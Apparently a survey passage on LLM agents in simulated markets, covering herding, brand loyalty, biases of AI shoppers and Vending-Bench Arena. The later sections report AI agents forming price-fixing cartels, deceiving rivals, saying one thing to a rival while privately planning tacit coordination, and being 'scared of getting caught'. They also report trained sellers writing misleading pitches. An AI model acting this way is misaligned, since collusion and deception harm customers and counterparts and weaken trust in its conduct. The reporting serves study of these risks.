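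### How a lead grows

The study's best-known result is the *Matthew effect*, sociologists' term for an early advantage that brings further advantages. In one run, most customers chose the same restaurant on day 1 because it was affordable and had a varied menu. They rated it 7.2 on average, while the few who went to its rival gave 6.0. The next day's customers saw those ratings, and the leader held almost the whole market until day 15.

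Zhao and colleagues describe two ways the lead reinforced itself. Good ratings attracted more customers, and more customers wrote more reviews, from which the owner could learn what to improve. The trailing restaurant had few reviews to learn from, and few customers were there to notice when it changed something.

A run counted as *winner-take-all* if one restaurant had more than 80% of the customers from the end of day 5 until day 15. This happened in six of the nine runs with individual customers and in one of the six with groups.

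However, a lead can last without reinforcing itself. The restaurant in the example had better dishes from the start, and customers might have kept choosing it for that reason even without ratings. To show that early luck matters, researchers would need to run the simulation several times from an identical start, or swap the two restaurants' reviews in one run.

The rule about daily meals can't create a leader by itself, but it makes any lead larger and more visible. A customer who leaves the trailing restaurant has to go to the leader, so each switch widens the gap by two meals. The rule also produces 750 meals in 15 days, which gives whichever restaurant is ahead a steady supply of reviews. The quality formula can add to the effect if a busy restaurant uses its higher income to cut prices or spend more on its dishes.

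A market can become this concentrated even when sellers have no strategy. *When AI Agents Compete for Jobs* (Chiu, Zhang and van der Schaar, 2025) introduces AI-Work, a simulated freelance platform where sellers bid for jobs and the platform chooses between them by price and reputation. The first simulations used 100 sellers that acted at random, without an LLM. When every job needed the same skill, a single seller could dominate the market, especially if it could do many jobs at once. The Gini coefficient, which is 0 when all sellers get equal amounts and close to 1 when one gets nearly everything, was 0.70. With 64 kinds of job and a separate reputation for each, it fell to 0.24 because sellers could lead in different niches.

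Chiu and colleagues think their result supports the one from the restaurant town. But their result also suggests a simpler explanation for what happened there. A public rating that turns past success into future sales may be enough to produce a dominant seller, regardless of how the owners behave.

### Why groups might weaken the lead

In the group runs, customers belonged to families, couples, or groups of friends or colleagues, and discussed where to eat before choosing. Zhao and colleagues use the reasons customers gave for their choices to explain the weaker lead. The table from *CompeteAI* shows how often each reason came up, in percent.

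| Reason for choosing a restaurant | Individuals | Groups |
|---|---|---|
| Core needs | 37.0 | 27.6 |
| Reputation | 29.4 | 10.7 |
| Signature dish | 18.1 | 22.4 |
| Trying something new | 7.2 | 14.9 |
| Brand loyalty | 4.6 | 16.9 |
| Affordability | 3.6 | 7.5 |

Groups cited reputation about a third as often as individuals did, and were twice as likely to want something new. According to Zhao and colleagues, this gave the trailing restaurant a chance to get its dishes noticed, learn from feedback and earn recommendations in reviews. The table also shows that groups cited brand loyalty more often. This may have helped the trailing restaurant too, because loyalty can help it keep its customers, whereas reputation draws customers towards the leader.

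Both explanations assume that the difference between individuals and groups is real, which is uncertain. There were only six group runs, so 16.7% is a single run. If grouping had no effect, a difference at least as large as this one (six of nine individual runs against one of six group runs) would still occur by chance about 12% of the time.

The 80% threshold could also have produced part of the difference. The study lists 15 groups, so a town of groups makes far fewer separate decisions a day than a town of 50 individuals, and the restaurants' shares vary more from day to day. If each customer or group independently picked the leader with 90% probability each day, the leader would have a 78% chance of staying above 80% of the market for ten days in a row in a town of 50 individuals, but only a 13% chance in a town of 15 equal-sized groups. The towns of groups would therefore rarely count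 as winner-take-all, even with an equally strong preference for the leader.

### Testing popularity in parallel worlds

In *LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades*, Hashemi, Ji and colleagues (2026) started many copies of the same market from zero and compared where each one ended, which the restaurant study did not do. The products were 48 newly generated songs, which the agents knew only by their titles and lyrics. Each agent picked four songs by title, read the lyrics and decided which to recommend.

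For each of 13 models, the researchers set up 17 separate worlds. In one, 1,440 agents chose songs without seeing anyone else's recommendations, which measured each song's own appeal. In each of the other 16, 720 agents saw how many recommendations every song had received so far. Eight of these worlds listed the songs in random order, and the other eight listed the most recommended first.

When agents could see the counts, different songs became hits in otherwise identical worlds. In all 13 models, a song's market share varied much more between worlds than between random halves of the agents who had chosen independently. In the worlds with ranked lists, the first 30 agents' choices predicted a song's later popularity better than its own appeal did, also in every model. Popularity among LLM customers can therefore reinforce itself rather than just reflect quality, and this may have happened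 in the restaurant town.

The design copies Music Lab, a 2006 experiment in which people downloaded unfamiliar songs, so the LLM results can be compared with human ones. Market shares departed from the songs' own appeal about four times as far in the LLM worlds as in the human worlds when the songs were ranked, and nine times as far when they weren't. People also corrected their early mistakes. In 15 of the 16 human worlds, popularity matched appeal more closely in the second half of the experiment than in the first. The LLM worlds showed no consistent correction, and the average change was close to zero when the songs were ranked. Hashemi and colleagues treat the comparison as rough because people heard and downloaded the songs, while the agents read lyrics and made recommendations.

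More capable models followed the crowd less. With ranked lists, GPT-5's choices departed from the songs' own appeal about as much as people's did, while those of the smallest model, Gemma 3 4B, departed more than eight times as much. Models designed for step-by-step reasoning were, on average, only slightly more unpredictable than people, and the others were more than twice as unpredictable. GPT-4, which ran the restaurant town, was not among the 13 models tested, but it is older than all of them and is not a reasoning model. The lead in the restaurant town may therefore be partly due to the weakness of 2023 models, and a town run by current models might have fewer restaurants that pull far ahead of their rivals.

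Unlike a song, a restaurant can respond to losing customers by rewriting its menu or cutting its prices. This might bring them back, or it might fail because so few customers remain to notice the change.

### Price wars and loyalty in the restaurant town

*Beyond Static Responses* (2025), a survey of LLM simulations, attributes "price wars, brand loyalty, and customer segmentation" to CompeteAI. CompeteAI's list of findings doesn't include a price war. An earlier version of the study, with 14 customers, reported that the two restaurants' prices tended to converge and that owners devised discounts and package deals. Convergence is not evidence of a price war, because prices can converge when one owner copies the other or when the cheaper restaurant raises its prices.

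The simulated town is also poorly suited to studying price wars. A lower price raises a dish's score, so competing price cuts would appear partly as better quality. Customers rarely gave affordability as their reason, but price may still have influenced them through the ratings.

The loyalty finding depends mostly on how Zhao and colleagues define loyalty. They count any choice based on past experience as brand loyalty, even when a diabetic customer returns for a good low-sugar soup. The 16.9% for groups therefore measures how often they mentioned earlier visits, whether or not they were loyal in a stricter sense.

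Price competition is easier to see in AI-Work, where sellers also compete on quality. Chiu and colleagues had eight LLMs and two sellers following simple fixed rules bid against each other for 100 rounds. A seller could skip bidding in any round to train, which improved its skill and helped its reputation. OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B relied on low prices, with winning bids that averaged 55% of what the client had offered to pay. It trained in only 3% of rounds and took the largest market share, 15%. Gemini 2.5 Flash trained in 13% of rounds, won with bids averaging 73%, and got 11% of the market. The two had almost the same reputation, 3.34 and 3.36 out of 5, so training less did little harm to GPT-OSS-120B's reputation. It may have made up for the missed training through the jobs it won, since sellers could also learn by working.

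In another experiment, the platform published the previous round's winning prices, and the LLM sellers bid lower and trained less than when the prices were secret. In the duopoly of Bichler and colleagues, by contrast, hiding rivals' prices made the market more competitive. AI-Work has more sellers, and each job goes to a single bidder, so the obvious response to learning the winning price is to bid a little less next time.

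### A week with a discount

A later paper, *LLM-Based Multi-Agent System for Simulating and Analyzing Marketing and Consumer Behavior* (Chu, Terhorst and colleagues, 2025), mainly examines the effect of a price cut in a simulated town. DeepSeek-V3 runs all 11 residents, who work, travel, talk to each other and eat for a week. They can buy meals at a fried chicken shop, a diner or a coffee shop, or use groceries at home. Each resident has a budget, an energy level that falls unless they eat, and a memory of past purchases and conversations.

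Only the customers are LLM agents here. The shops follow fixed settings, so the diner and the coffee shop couldn't respond when the chicken shop cut its prices by 20% midweek. A price war was therefore impossible, and the experiment tests how customers react to a discount.

The chicken shop's revenue rose 51%, from $100.60 on day 2 to $152.11 on day 3. If every sale on day 3 was at the reduced price, the shop sold almost 90% more food. Its share of the town's restaurant spending was 41% that day, up from 30% on day 1, while the diner's share fell from 62% to 48%. On days 5 and 6, after the discount, the chicken shop's share varied between 17% and 37%.

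In Chu and colleagues' figures, the chicken shop gained about $51 between days 2 and 3, and at least half of that must have been extra spending on restaurant meals, possibly by residents who would otherwise have eaten at home. The diner's revenue fell by 7%, or about $13, and the coffee shop can't have lost more than $10, because its revenue stayed between $30 and $40 a day throughout. These figures conflict with the paper's conclusion that the discount mainly moved customers from one restaurant to another without increasing total spending, as studies of real promotions have found.

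It is also uncertain how much of the gain the discount caused. With 11 customers, a few meals can move a shop's share by several percentage points. The chicken shop's share differed by 20 points between two days without a discount, more than the 11 points it gained from day 1 to day 3. Chu and colleagues do not report a matching week at full price, which would have shown how much sales vary without a discount.

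Chu and colleagues also looked for loyalty in the record of where residents ate. Kevin, Rebecca and Sophie went to the chicken shop on consecutive days during the discount, and Alex, Jordan and Sophie were repeat customers later in the week. The researchers take this as a sign that the promotion formed habits that outlasted it.

Only Sophie is in both groups, so the evidence that a discount turned into a habit rests on one customer. Even during the discount, Kevin may have eaten at the chicken shop for convenience, because he works there. He and several other residents also kept returning to the diner, which never lowered its prices, so repeat visits were evidently common without a promotion. The shops differed in menu and location as well as price, and any of these differences could explain why Sophie came back. Only later experiments on customer choice separated loyalty from taste.

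## Experiments on customer choice and brand loyalty

In economics, loyalty is the effect of a past purchase alone on later choices. The repeat visits in Chu and colleagues' simulated town could not isolate this effect.

### Why customers come back

A repeat purchase can have at least four causes, and only one of them, habit, counts as loyalty. A customer with stable tastes would choose the same seller twice even without remembering the first purchase. A good public rating attracts both new and returning customers. A seller that always appears at the top of the list may be chosen each time because of its position.

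LLM customers can look loyal because a model tends to give the same answer to the same question. *Auditing Preferences for Brands and Cultures in LLMs* (2026) collected recommendations from three AI assistants in a range of categories. On average, GPT named its favourite in 75.9% of 207 responses, Gemini in 71.2% and DeepSeek in 70.3%. At those rates, a customer with no memory of earlier purchases would still pick the favourite twice in a row about half the time or more. *Identifying Present-Biased Discount Functions in Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (2025) points out that household purchase data similarly mix lasting taste with the effect of past purchases.

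### A test that isolates habit

Researchers could separate habit from the other causes by randomising the first purchase:

1. Two sellers, A and B, offer the same quality at the same price. A coin toss decides where each customer agent buys first. The agent gets the same satisfactory result from either seller, and the purchase goes into its memory.
2. The agent then chooses freely between the two, which appear in random order and have equal ratings.
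3. The researchers repeat the choice with new agents, raising the first seller's price in small steps until only half of the agents return to it.

Because of the coin toss, agents that prefer A are as likely to start at B as at A, so at equal prices taste alone would bring half of the agents back to their first seller. A higher return rate could still be due to caution, since agents have evidence that their first seller delivered and no information about the other. To test this, experimenters could give a control group the same information in a report that another customer bought from that seller and was satisfied. If agents that made the purchase themselves choose the seller more often than the control group does, the difference is due to the purchase itself.

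The logit demand model shows what the test would measure. Suppose there is no outside option, the habit bonus is worth $b$ in price, and the first seller charges $d$ more than the other. Then

$$P(\text{repurchase})=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(b-d)/\mu}}$$

With $\mu$ = 0.25, as in the worked duopoly, and a bonus of 0.25, the repurchase rate at equal prices is $e/(1+e)$, or 73%. It falls to 65% if the first seller charges 0.10 more, and to 50% if it charges 0.25 more, a price gap equal to the bonus.

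Without a coin toss to assign each customer's first seller, a repurchase rate of 73% could come from taste alone. If each customer has a favourite seller and values it as much as a price cut of 0.41, they buy there 84% of the time, and two purchases in a row are from the same seller 73% of the time. In the randomised test, these customers would return to their first seller only 50% of the time.

Now suppose customers have this taste as well as the habit bonus of 0.25. At equal prices, only 64% return, because half started at the seller they like less. But the price gap at which half leave is still 0.25, so this gap is a better measure of loyalty than the repurchase rate.

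The price gap also helps when customers are very decisive. If $\mu$ were 0.05, the same bonus of 0.25 would bring back 99% of customers, so doubling it would barely change the share who return. *A Cue's Hidden Price* (Buecheler, Berbeglia and Guo, 2026) found a similar problem with marketing claims such as "Recommended by audio experts." The study showed LLM shoppers two matched products, added a claim to one, and raised its price until the shoppers chose it only half the time. In six conditions, shoppers chose the product with the claim at least 95% of the time when prices were equal, but the price premiums that offset the claims ranged from 1.6% to 21.4%. The same method could measure loyalty as a price premium if a record of a past purchase replaced the claim.

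Nobody appears to have published such a test, so we have no direct evidence on whether LLM customers are loyal in the economic sense. Most shopping experiments give each agent one purchase and no history. *Evaluating Brand Retrieval and Ranking in Large Language Model Recommendations* (2026), for example, used fresh sessions and left the effect of a user's earlier chats to future research. *The Dynamic Verifiable Multi-Agent Human Agentic Loyalty Loop (DVM-HALL) Model* (2026) outlines an experiment with repeated purchases, but it compares familiar brands with neutral ones, and people already know the familiar brands before their first purchase.

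### Low prices first, high prices later

Economists treat loyalty as a *switching cost*, something a customer gives up by leaving a seller. *Identifying Present-Biased Discount Functions* cites Farrell and Klemperer (2007) as describing brand loyalty as a classic case that locks customers in. Switching costs give a firm a reason to lower its price, to win customers who will be easier to keep, and an opposing reason to raise it, to earn more from the customers it already has.

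A two-period version of the worked duopoly illustrates these incentives. Each of the 100 customers buys one unit per period from one of the two firms and doesn't think ahead. Customers start with no attachment to either firm, but in the second period each has a habit bonus of 0.25 for the firm it bought from in the first. Each firm charges all its customers the same price and values profit equally in both periods.

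| | First-period price | Second-period price | Total profit per firm |
|---|---|---|---|
| No loyalty | 1.50 | 1.50 | 50 |
| Habit bonus of 0.25 | 1.30 | 1.64 | 47 |

In the second period, about a fifth fewer customers move in response to a small price difference. Undercutting therefore gains a firm less, and the equilibrium price rises to 1.64. In the first period, both firms anticipate that one more customer will raise their second-period profit by about 0.20. Each cuts its margin by that amount to attract customers, so the first-period price falls to 1.30.

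In this example, loyalty slightly lowers the firms' total profit, because they lose more to competition in the first period than they gain in the second. The result could differ if new customers kept arriving, since a firm would have to use one price both to attract newcomers and to profit from regulars.

The example also shows that low prices followed by high ones are not always predatory pricing, since both firms stay in the market throughout. But if LLM customers have no loyalty, a firm agent that sells at a loss early on to build a customer base is wasting its money.

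### What AI shoppers respond to

The evidence on single purchases is much better. For *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?* (2025), Allouah, Besbes and colleagues built a mock online shop that displays eight products in two rows of four. They generated 500 random versions of the page for each of eight product categories, varying the products' positions, badges, prices, ratings and numbers of reviews. Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash then each chose a product to buy for a typical person.

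The table shows how often each model would choose a product after one change, if it chose that product 10% of the time before the change. The price-cut figures follow from the study's estimated price coefficients.

| Change | Claude Sonnet 4 | GPT-4.1 | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Price 10% lower | 11.6% | 11.6% | 12.3% |
| Rating 0.1 stars higher | 15.4% | 20.3% | 16.0% |
| "Overall Pick" badge | 24.3% | 19.9% | 42.6% |
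| "Sponsored" badge | 8.9% | 8.0% | 7.9% |

A rating increase of 0.1 stars helped a seller more than a 10% price cut. The models' price sensitivity was broadly similar to that of human shoppers, but their response to ratings and badges was unusually strong. When one of several otherwise identical products was slightly cheaper, GPT-4.1 failed to choose it about 9% of the time.

Product position also affected the models' choices. For Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4.1, moving a product from the bottom row to the top offset roughly a doubling of its price, while for Gemini it offset a 17% increase. GPT-4.1 also strongly favoured the first column. The estimates imply that it would choose the top-left of eight identical products 37% of the time. If the layout never changed, two purchases in a row would match about 21% of the time, compared with 12.5% for random choices, and a researcher who counted repeat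 purchases could mistake the difference for loyalty. Telling the models to ignore position reduced the effect only slightly.

A model's product preferences can change between versions, even if they are stable within one. When Google replaced the preview of Gemini 2.5 Flash with the official release, the model switched from favoring products in the bottom row to favoring those in the top row, and market shares changed substantially. A seller could therefore lose regular AI customers because of a software update, even if neither it nor its rivals changed their offers.

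### The first offer usually wins

The order in which replies arrive can affect an agent's choice more than the order of a list. Bansal, Hua and colleagues (2025) studied customer agents in *Magentic Marketplace*, a simulated market from Microsoft where the agents search for restaurants or building contractors, ask about prices and services, receive offers and pay for one. The agents accepted the first offer 60% to 100% of the time, and GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5 always did so in some tests. The bias was weakest when GPT-4.1 hired contractors, where it accepted the first offer 60% of the time and the third 13.3% of the time.

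A business's position in the search results made little difference to the stronger models. This seems to conflict with the results from the mock shop, but agents there had to choose directly from the page, while here they could write to all three listed businesses before buying.

Agents' preference for first offers would complicate any study of repeat purchases. An agent that remembered its last seller might write to that seller first, receive its offer first and accept it, even if it didn't otherwise prefer that seller. A test for loyalty should therefore randomise the order of replies. Bansal and colleagues could not test whether this happens because their markets had no purchase history.

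When the search returned 100 results instead of 3, these customers' total gains fell by 4.3% with GPT-4o, 44% with GPT-5 at minimal reasoning, and 65.4% with Claude Sonnet 4. Most models contacted only a few businesses, however many they saw. A new seller with a better offer may therefore gain little from appearing in the results if agents don't write to it, or if its offer arrives second.

Newer models still differ widely in what they buy. In *PriceBench*, Kireyev (2026) gave 28 models, including GPT-5.4, 3,600 choices between real New York hotels, each presented in two orders. Five small models picked the first hotel 88% to 100% of the time, regardless of what it offered. The other 23 responded to the hotels' features, and the more capable ones did so more consistently, but their preferences differed. In the two-hotel choices, GPT-5.4 booked rooms at an average of $247 a night, while Phi-4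 Mini, a small Microsoft model, averaged $393.

### Famous names

Brand recognition can look like loyalty even when the customer has never bought anything. In *Incumbent Advantage*, Chu and Hou (2026) offered GPT-4o-mini, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 3 Flash ten skincare products with identical prices, ratings and descriptions. One had a real brand name, such as CeraVe, and the other nine had invented names. The models recommended the real brand in all 670 trials.

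A small discount or a slightly better rating was enough to overcome that preference. In comparisons between a real and an invented brand, the models chose the invented one half the time once it was about 7.3% cheaper or had a rating 0.075 stars higher. Both figures are interpolations. The models chose the invented brand less than 6% of the time when the products were identical and about two-thirds of the time at the smallest discount tested, so the true price threshold could be anywhere between no discount and that one. Claude was also much harder to sway with a better rating than the other two models were.

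Among real hotels, brand preferences are less uniform. Kireyev found that 11 of the 23 responsive models preferred all five major chains to comparable independent hotels. The number fell to 7 after he controlled for neighbourhood, which suggests that part of the apparent brand preference was a preference for location. GPT-5.4's preference for Wyndham hotels was the strongest, and after this adjustment it still multiplied the odds of a booking by about 3.4.

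*Beyond Offline A/B Testing* (2026) uses the term "brand loyalty" for the effect of a familiar name on simulated shoppers. A product received 468 likes from them under the name Neutrogena, but 332 after the researchers renamed it "Neutrovia". This shows the value of a familiar brand, but not whether buying Neutrogena once makes a shopper more likely to buy it again.

The difference matters for pricing. Models acquire brand recognition mostly in training, before the simulation begins, so a firm can't build it by selling cheaply in the first month. Recognition can protect an established brand from a newcomer, but it doesn't give firms an incentive to cut prices first and raise them later.

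### Customers who keep paying sellers that cheat

Erlei and Meub (2026), in *LLM-Agent Interactions on Markets with Information Asymmetries*, come closer to testing loyalty, because their customers buy repeatedly and can sometimes recognise the sellers. They simulated a market for *credence goods*, such as car repairs, where the seller knows better than the customer what the customer needs. GPT-5.1 played four sellers and four customers for 16 rounds, with 15 markets in each condition.

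In each round, a customer is equally likely to have a big or a small problem, and only the sellers know which. The expensive treatment costs the seller 6 and solves either problem, while the cheap one costs 2 and solves only the small one. A solved problem is worth 10 to the customer, who can also stay out of the market and keep 1.60. Sellers post a price for each treatment, but in the unregulated version they can provide the cheap one and charge for the expensive one.

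AI sellers with no stated goal, or told to maximise their own payoff, gave customers with big problems the cheap treatment 87% to 100% of the time. Human sellers in an earlier experiment with nearly the same rules did so 36% to 73% of the time. Fraud almost disappeared when the AI sellers were prompted to care only about fairness or only about the total payoff.

Customers looked mainly at the price. Few bought at first, but sellers soon lowered their prices, and from about the fourth round nearly all customers were buying. The cheap treatment solves the problem half the time, so buying from a seller who always provides it is worth 5 on average, and a customer who pays more than 3.40 would do better to stay out. In unregulated markets where sellers were self-interested and customers could recognise them, customers paid an average of 4.11. They earned about 0.87 per round, little more than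 half of what they would have made by staying out.

The customers saw their losses after each round but didn't respond by disciplining the sellers. Their mistake was to keep buying at all, since all four sellers cheated and switching between them would not have helped much. Letting customers recognise sellers didn't consistently help. It reduced customers' total income from $160 to $55 per market when sellers were told to maximise their own payoff, but raised it from $103 to $184 when sellers had no stated goal.

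Trade was also highly concentrated. On average, a seller that had any customers in a round served between 2.5 and 4 of the four customers, compared with about 1.6 in the human markets. In half the conditions, the researchers shuffled the sellers' labels every round so that customers could not deliberately return to the same seller. Concentration was higher when the labels were shuffled in seven of the eight comparisons. Loyalty can't explain the concentration in those conditions. More likely, the four customers, all copies of the same model, were given the same prices and made the same choice.

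This doesn't rule out loyalty in the markets where customers could recognise sellers. Concentration would also fall if different customers habitually bought from different sellers. Repurchase rates at equal prices would help to separate the two explanations, but the comparison with human markets doesn't include them.

### Sellers that adapt to AI customers

Sellers can exploit these tendencies without changing their products. Allouah and colleagues showed an AI seller the competitors' market shares and had it rewrite one product's description. The product's share rose by an average of 2.7 percentage points with Claude Sonnet 4 as the customer, 4.8 with Gemini 2.5 Flash and 5.6 with GPT-4.1. Most rewrites had no clear effect, but a quarter produced large gains, up to 23.6 points for a phone case.

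One seller's marketing can take customers from all the others, which is an externality. In another of Chu and Hou's experiments, the famous brand's share of recommendations fell from 100% to 19.8% when one invented brand added authoritative claims to its description, including fabricated clinical evidence. When all nine invented brands made such claims, the famous brand's share recovered to 93.8%, because the claims no longer distinguished its rivals from each other. Each invented brand had a reason to make the claims regardless of what the others did, but almost all of the benefit disappeared once they all made them.

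In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) tested whether sellers become more deceptive when they are trained to win customers. Two small open models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, wrote pairs of sales pitches for real electronics products on Amazon. GPT-4o-mini played 20 customers with different personalities, who commented on each pair and chose one pitch. El and Zou then trained the models on the winning pitches. In a second version, the models also learned to predict the customers' comments. GPT-4o then checked pitches for new products against the original product descriptions.

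| Model and training | Win rate against the untrained model | Misleading pitches before training | After training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, winning pitches | 56.3% | 2.28% | 2.41% |
| Llama, pitches and comments | 55.9% | 2.28% | 2.60% |
| Qwen, winning pitches | 50.1% | 0.91% | 1.43% |
| Qwen, pitches and comments | 50.5% | 0.91% | 1.27% |

In one example, the trained model described a watch case as soft silicone, although the product description didn't mention silicone. People also preferred the trained Llama model's pitch in 520 of 925 comparisons.

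The study's summary reports that a 6.3% increase in sales came with a 14.0% rise in deceptive marketing. The figures come from different versions of the training, and the first is a win rate 6.3 points above 50%, not a volume of sales. The second is a relative increase from 2.28% to 2.60%, or about three more misleading pitches among 1,024 test products. This difference could be due to chance, although the rate rose in all four versions. Qwen's pitches also became more misleading while its win rate hardly changed, which doesn't fit a simple trade of honesty for sales.

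In El and Zou's study, customers chose once, based only on the pitch, and never received the product, so a misleading seller had no repeat business to lose. Repeat business might make honesty profitable, but only if customers leave sellers that have cheated them, and GPT-5.1's customers largely failed to do so.

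## Vending machines competing for a simulated year

In Vending-Bench Arena, a simulation by the AI testing company Andon Labs, several LLM agents run rival vending machines at one location for a simulated year. Unlike the sellers in El and Zou's study, they deal with the same suppliers and rivals for long enough that a lie or broken promise may eventually hurt the agent responsible. The agents can also email, trade with and pay each other, so they can explicitly agree to form a cartel, whereas sellers in most of the pricing games could coordinate only through their prices.

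### The task for a single machine

The arena adds rivals to a single-player simulation, which Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2* describes in detail. One agent gets $500, a vending machine in San Francisco and a year to make as much money as it can. The work follows a cycle:

1. The agent searches the internet for wholesalers, negotiates by email and places an order.
2. The goods arrive at a storage site, sometimes late.
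3. The agent moves them into the machine and sets the prices.
4. The program calculates sales from factors such as the prices, the day of the week, the season and the weather.
5. Card payments reach the agent's account within a day, but the agent has to collect cash from the machine.

The agent has tools for taking notes and setting reminders. It pays a fee of $2 a day, and the run ends early if it fails to pay for more than ten days in a row. The suppliers are simulated. According to The Decoder, GPT-4o wrote their emails in the original version of the test. Some suppliers quote unreasonable prices or try bait-and-switch tactics, and reliable ones can go out of business. Unhappy customers can ask for refunds at any time.

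Agents are scored only on their bank balance at the end of the year. According to elizaOS, an open-source project that rebuilt the test, the original version also counted unsold stock and cash left in the machine. Under the current rule, an agent gains nothing from unsold stock or a good reputation once the year ends, so it should let its stock run down before the last day.

According to slides published by the conference organiser AI Engineer (2026), a run lasts 2,000 turns, compared with 175 or fewer for the other benchmarks listed.

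The best models still earn less than half of the possible profit. Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2* estimates about $63,000 for a strong human strategy, while the highest single-player average in November 2026 was $16,484, by Google's Gemini 4 Carbon. A low balance in the arena can therefore come from poor management as easily as from tough competition.

### What the rivals change

In the arena, each agent has its own machine and score. The agents write to each other under human pseudonyms. They know that the others are AI models but not which ones, according to *Клод Опус 5 став "безжальним", керуючи торговельним автоматом* (Сизов, 2026), a Ukrainian account of TechCrunch's report on the July 2026 round. They can also write to their "management", which in that round always replied that it had received the report and might or might not act on it, but never acted.

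Trading complicates the relationship between rivals. If an agent buys drinks at $1.20 and resells some to a rival at $1.40, it earns 20 cents on each bottle, so it loses less when customers go to the rival's machine. It can also threaten to stop supplying the rival.

The fixed end date should make price agreements harder to sustain. Nobody can punish a price cut made on the last day, so each agent has a reason to cut then. If everyone expects those cuts, keeping prices high the day before can't preserve cooperation, so agents have a reason to cut that day too, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier day. The folk theorem's result that many outcomes are possible depends on the game having no known last round. People in experiments often cooperate for most of a finite game anyway, and LLM agents might do the same.

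The arena has many products, changing costs and stock that runs out, so there is no single competitive price to compare the agents' prices with. The evidence on collusion comes instead from the agents' emails and written reasoning.

### From Opus 4.6 to Fable 5

The first cartel to attract wide attention came in February 2026, when Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 formed one to fix prices in the arena, as Futurism reported. The model had just set a single-player record of about $8,000. Its prompt had told it to do "whatever it takes to maximise your bank balance" (Manthorpe, 2026, *Claude Opus 4.6*).

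Collusion and deception did not reliably help the models that used them. According to *Andon Labs*, an aggregator page by Distill Intelligence, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 beat Claude Opus 4.7 in the arena without deceiving anyone. Opus 4.7 had earned more when each model ran a machine without rivals, $10,937 against GPT-5.5's $7,524.

Opus 4.8 followed in May. It scored much lower than Opus 4.7 in the single-player test but behaved better than the Claude models since Opus 4.6. Andon Labs' *Learnings from testing Claude Opus 4.8* (2026) also describes it as "scared of getting caught", so it is unclear whether it objected to cheating or only to the risk.

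Price fixing returned with the next model, Claude Fable 5. Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* (2026) covers five arena runs against Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5. Fable 5 was the only model that ever proposed fixing prices, but it finished behind both of the others. Opus 4.8 accepted such proposals, and GPT-5.5 never did.

Fable 5 made one of its proposals in response to a price war. It noted that it and a rival called Owen were both "getting squeezed by penny wars", and considered offering him an agreement. Earlier in the same run, it had ruled out price-fixing as "unethical and illegal, even in a simulation". Now it reasoned that an agreement could pass as "market stabilization" and that, at worst, Owen would ignore it. GPT-4's notes in the pricing duopoly also suggested that it wanted to avoid price wars, but those agents could not propose a truce.

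Fable 5 sent about six times as many emails to other agents as Opus 4.8, so it had more opportunities to propose a deal. That explains only part of the difference, because the share of its emails about coordination was also more than twice as high. In a separate set of business simulations, Fable 5 formed cartels in 9 of 12 runs and Opus 4.8 in 4 of 12. If the two models were equally prone to collude, a gap at least this large would occur about 10% of the time. The result points in the same direction as the arena runs but is not conclusive.

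Fable 5 refused to commit insurance fraud even when Andon Labs tried to make it. The company speculates that the model's limits depend on how easily someone could detect an act rather than how much harm it does. The contrast between two kinds of misconduct in one model is weak evidence for this. Another possible explanation is that the training material condemns insurance fraud more clearly than an email about prices.

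Refusing a price agreement doesn't necessarily mean that a model competes on price, either. NeuronFeed's *Claude Fable 5 shows increased deception and price fixing* quotes Fable 5 telling a rival that it "can't and won't" join any price agreement. In its private reasoning, however, it planned to match the others' higher prices because this would probably be most profitable for everyone. This is tacit coordination, which would not be included in a count of cartels.

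### The $2.15 agreement

The July round matched Claude Opus 5 with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and the Chinese model Kimi K3. All three were buying drinks for $1.50 a bottle. Sol proposed that nobody sell for less than $2.15 and told the others they would all sell out at a profit within a couple of days. Once they agreed, it lowered its price to $2.14, according to the TechCrunch passage quoted by Reece (2026).

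Opus 5's water sales fell to zero overnight, as Сизов recounts. This suggests that customers went almost entirely to the cheapest machine, as in the winner-takes-all market of Bichler and colleagues. In such a market, Sol's move was very profitable. Suppose the three machines together sell 90 bottles a day:

| Prices | Sol's sales | Sol's daily profit |
|---|---|---|
| All three charge $2.15 | 30 | $19.50 |
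| Sol charges $2.14, the others $2.15 | 90 | $57.60 |
| All three charge $2.14 | 30 | $19.20 |
| All three charge $1.50 | 30 | $0 |

Sol gains $38.10 in a day by undercutting the agreed price. If the others match its price, Sol earns only 30 cents a day less than under the agreement, so it would take 127 days to lose what it gained. If they cut their prices to cost, it would take two days. A cartel in this market therefore needs members who will start a costly price war, because matching a one-cent cut does almost nothing to deter undercutting.

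Opus 5 only matched price cuts. It accused Sol of manipulation by email, but said it would not report Sol to management because it considered the move competitive, not fraudulent. It then lowered its price to $2.14. In response, Sol complained to management and asked it to fine or disqualify Opus 5. Tran and Yu's trained models also matched price cuts without starting a price war.

Sol's trick is the best-known episode, but Opus 5 broke more agreements. Andon Labs counted 11 broken by Opus 5, 2 by Sol and 1 by Kimi K3, according to the Japanese aggregator TechFeed's summary of a TechCrunch report. These counts don't adjust for how many agreements each model made, so they don't show which model broke the largest share. In one case, Opus 5 abandoned a deal with Kimi K3 and didn't tell it for a week, while both of Kimi K3's rivals undercut its prices.

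Opus 5 also started wholesaling without being told to, offering rivals bulk discounts if they followed its retail prices. Fable 5 had planned something similar a month earlier, writing about locking a competitor into a "dependent relationship" in which Fable 5 controlled the supply. Such an arrangement addresses the weakness of the $2.15 agreement, because a supplier can punish a rival that charges other prices by withholding the discount, without cutting its own prices.

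Opus 5's record average of $11,182 comes from Andon Labs' single-player leaderboard, but several news reports confused it with the results of this round. TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* attributes the figure to a year of "competitive vending machine operation", and Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026) presents it as the outcome of the three-way contest. Opus 5 had no rivals in the single-player runs, so the money can't have come from forming or betraying cartels.

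### A round without cartels

The latest published arena round is from September 2026. In Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026), the three models each ran a machine alone six times and then played four games against each other.

| Model | Average balance alone | Average balance in the arena | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Sol | $14,428 | $10,530 | −27% |
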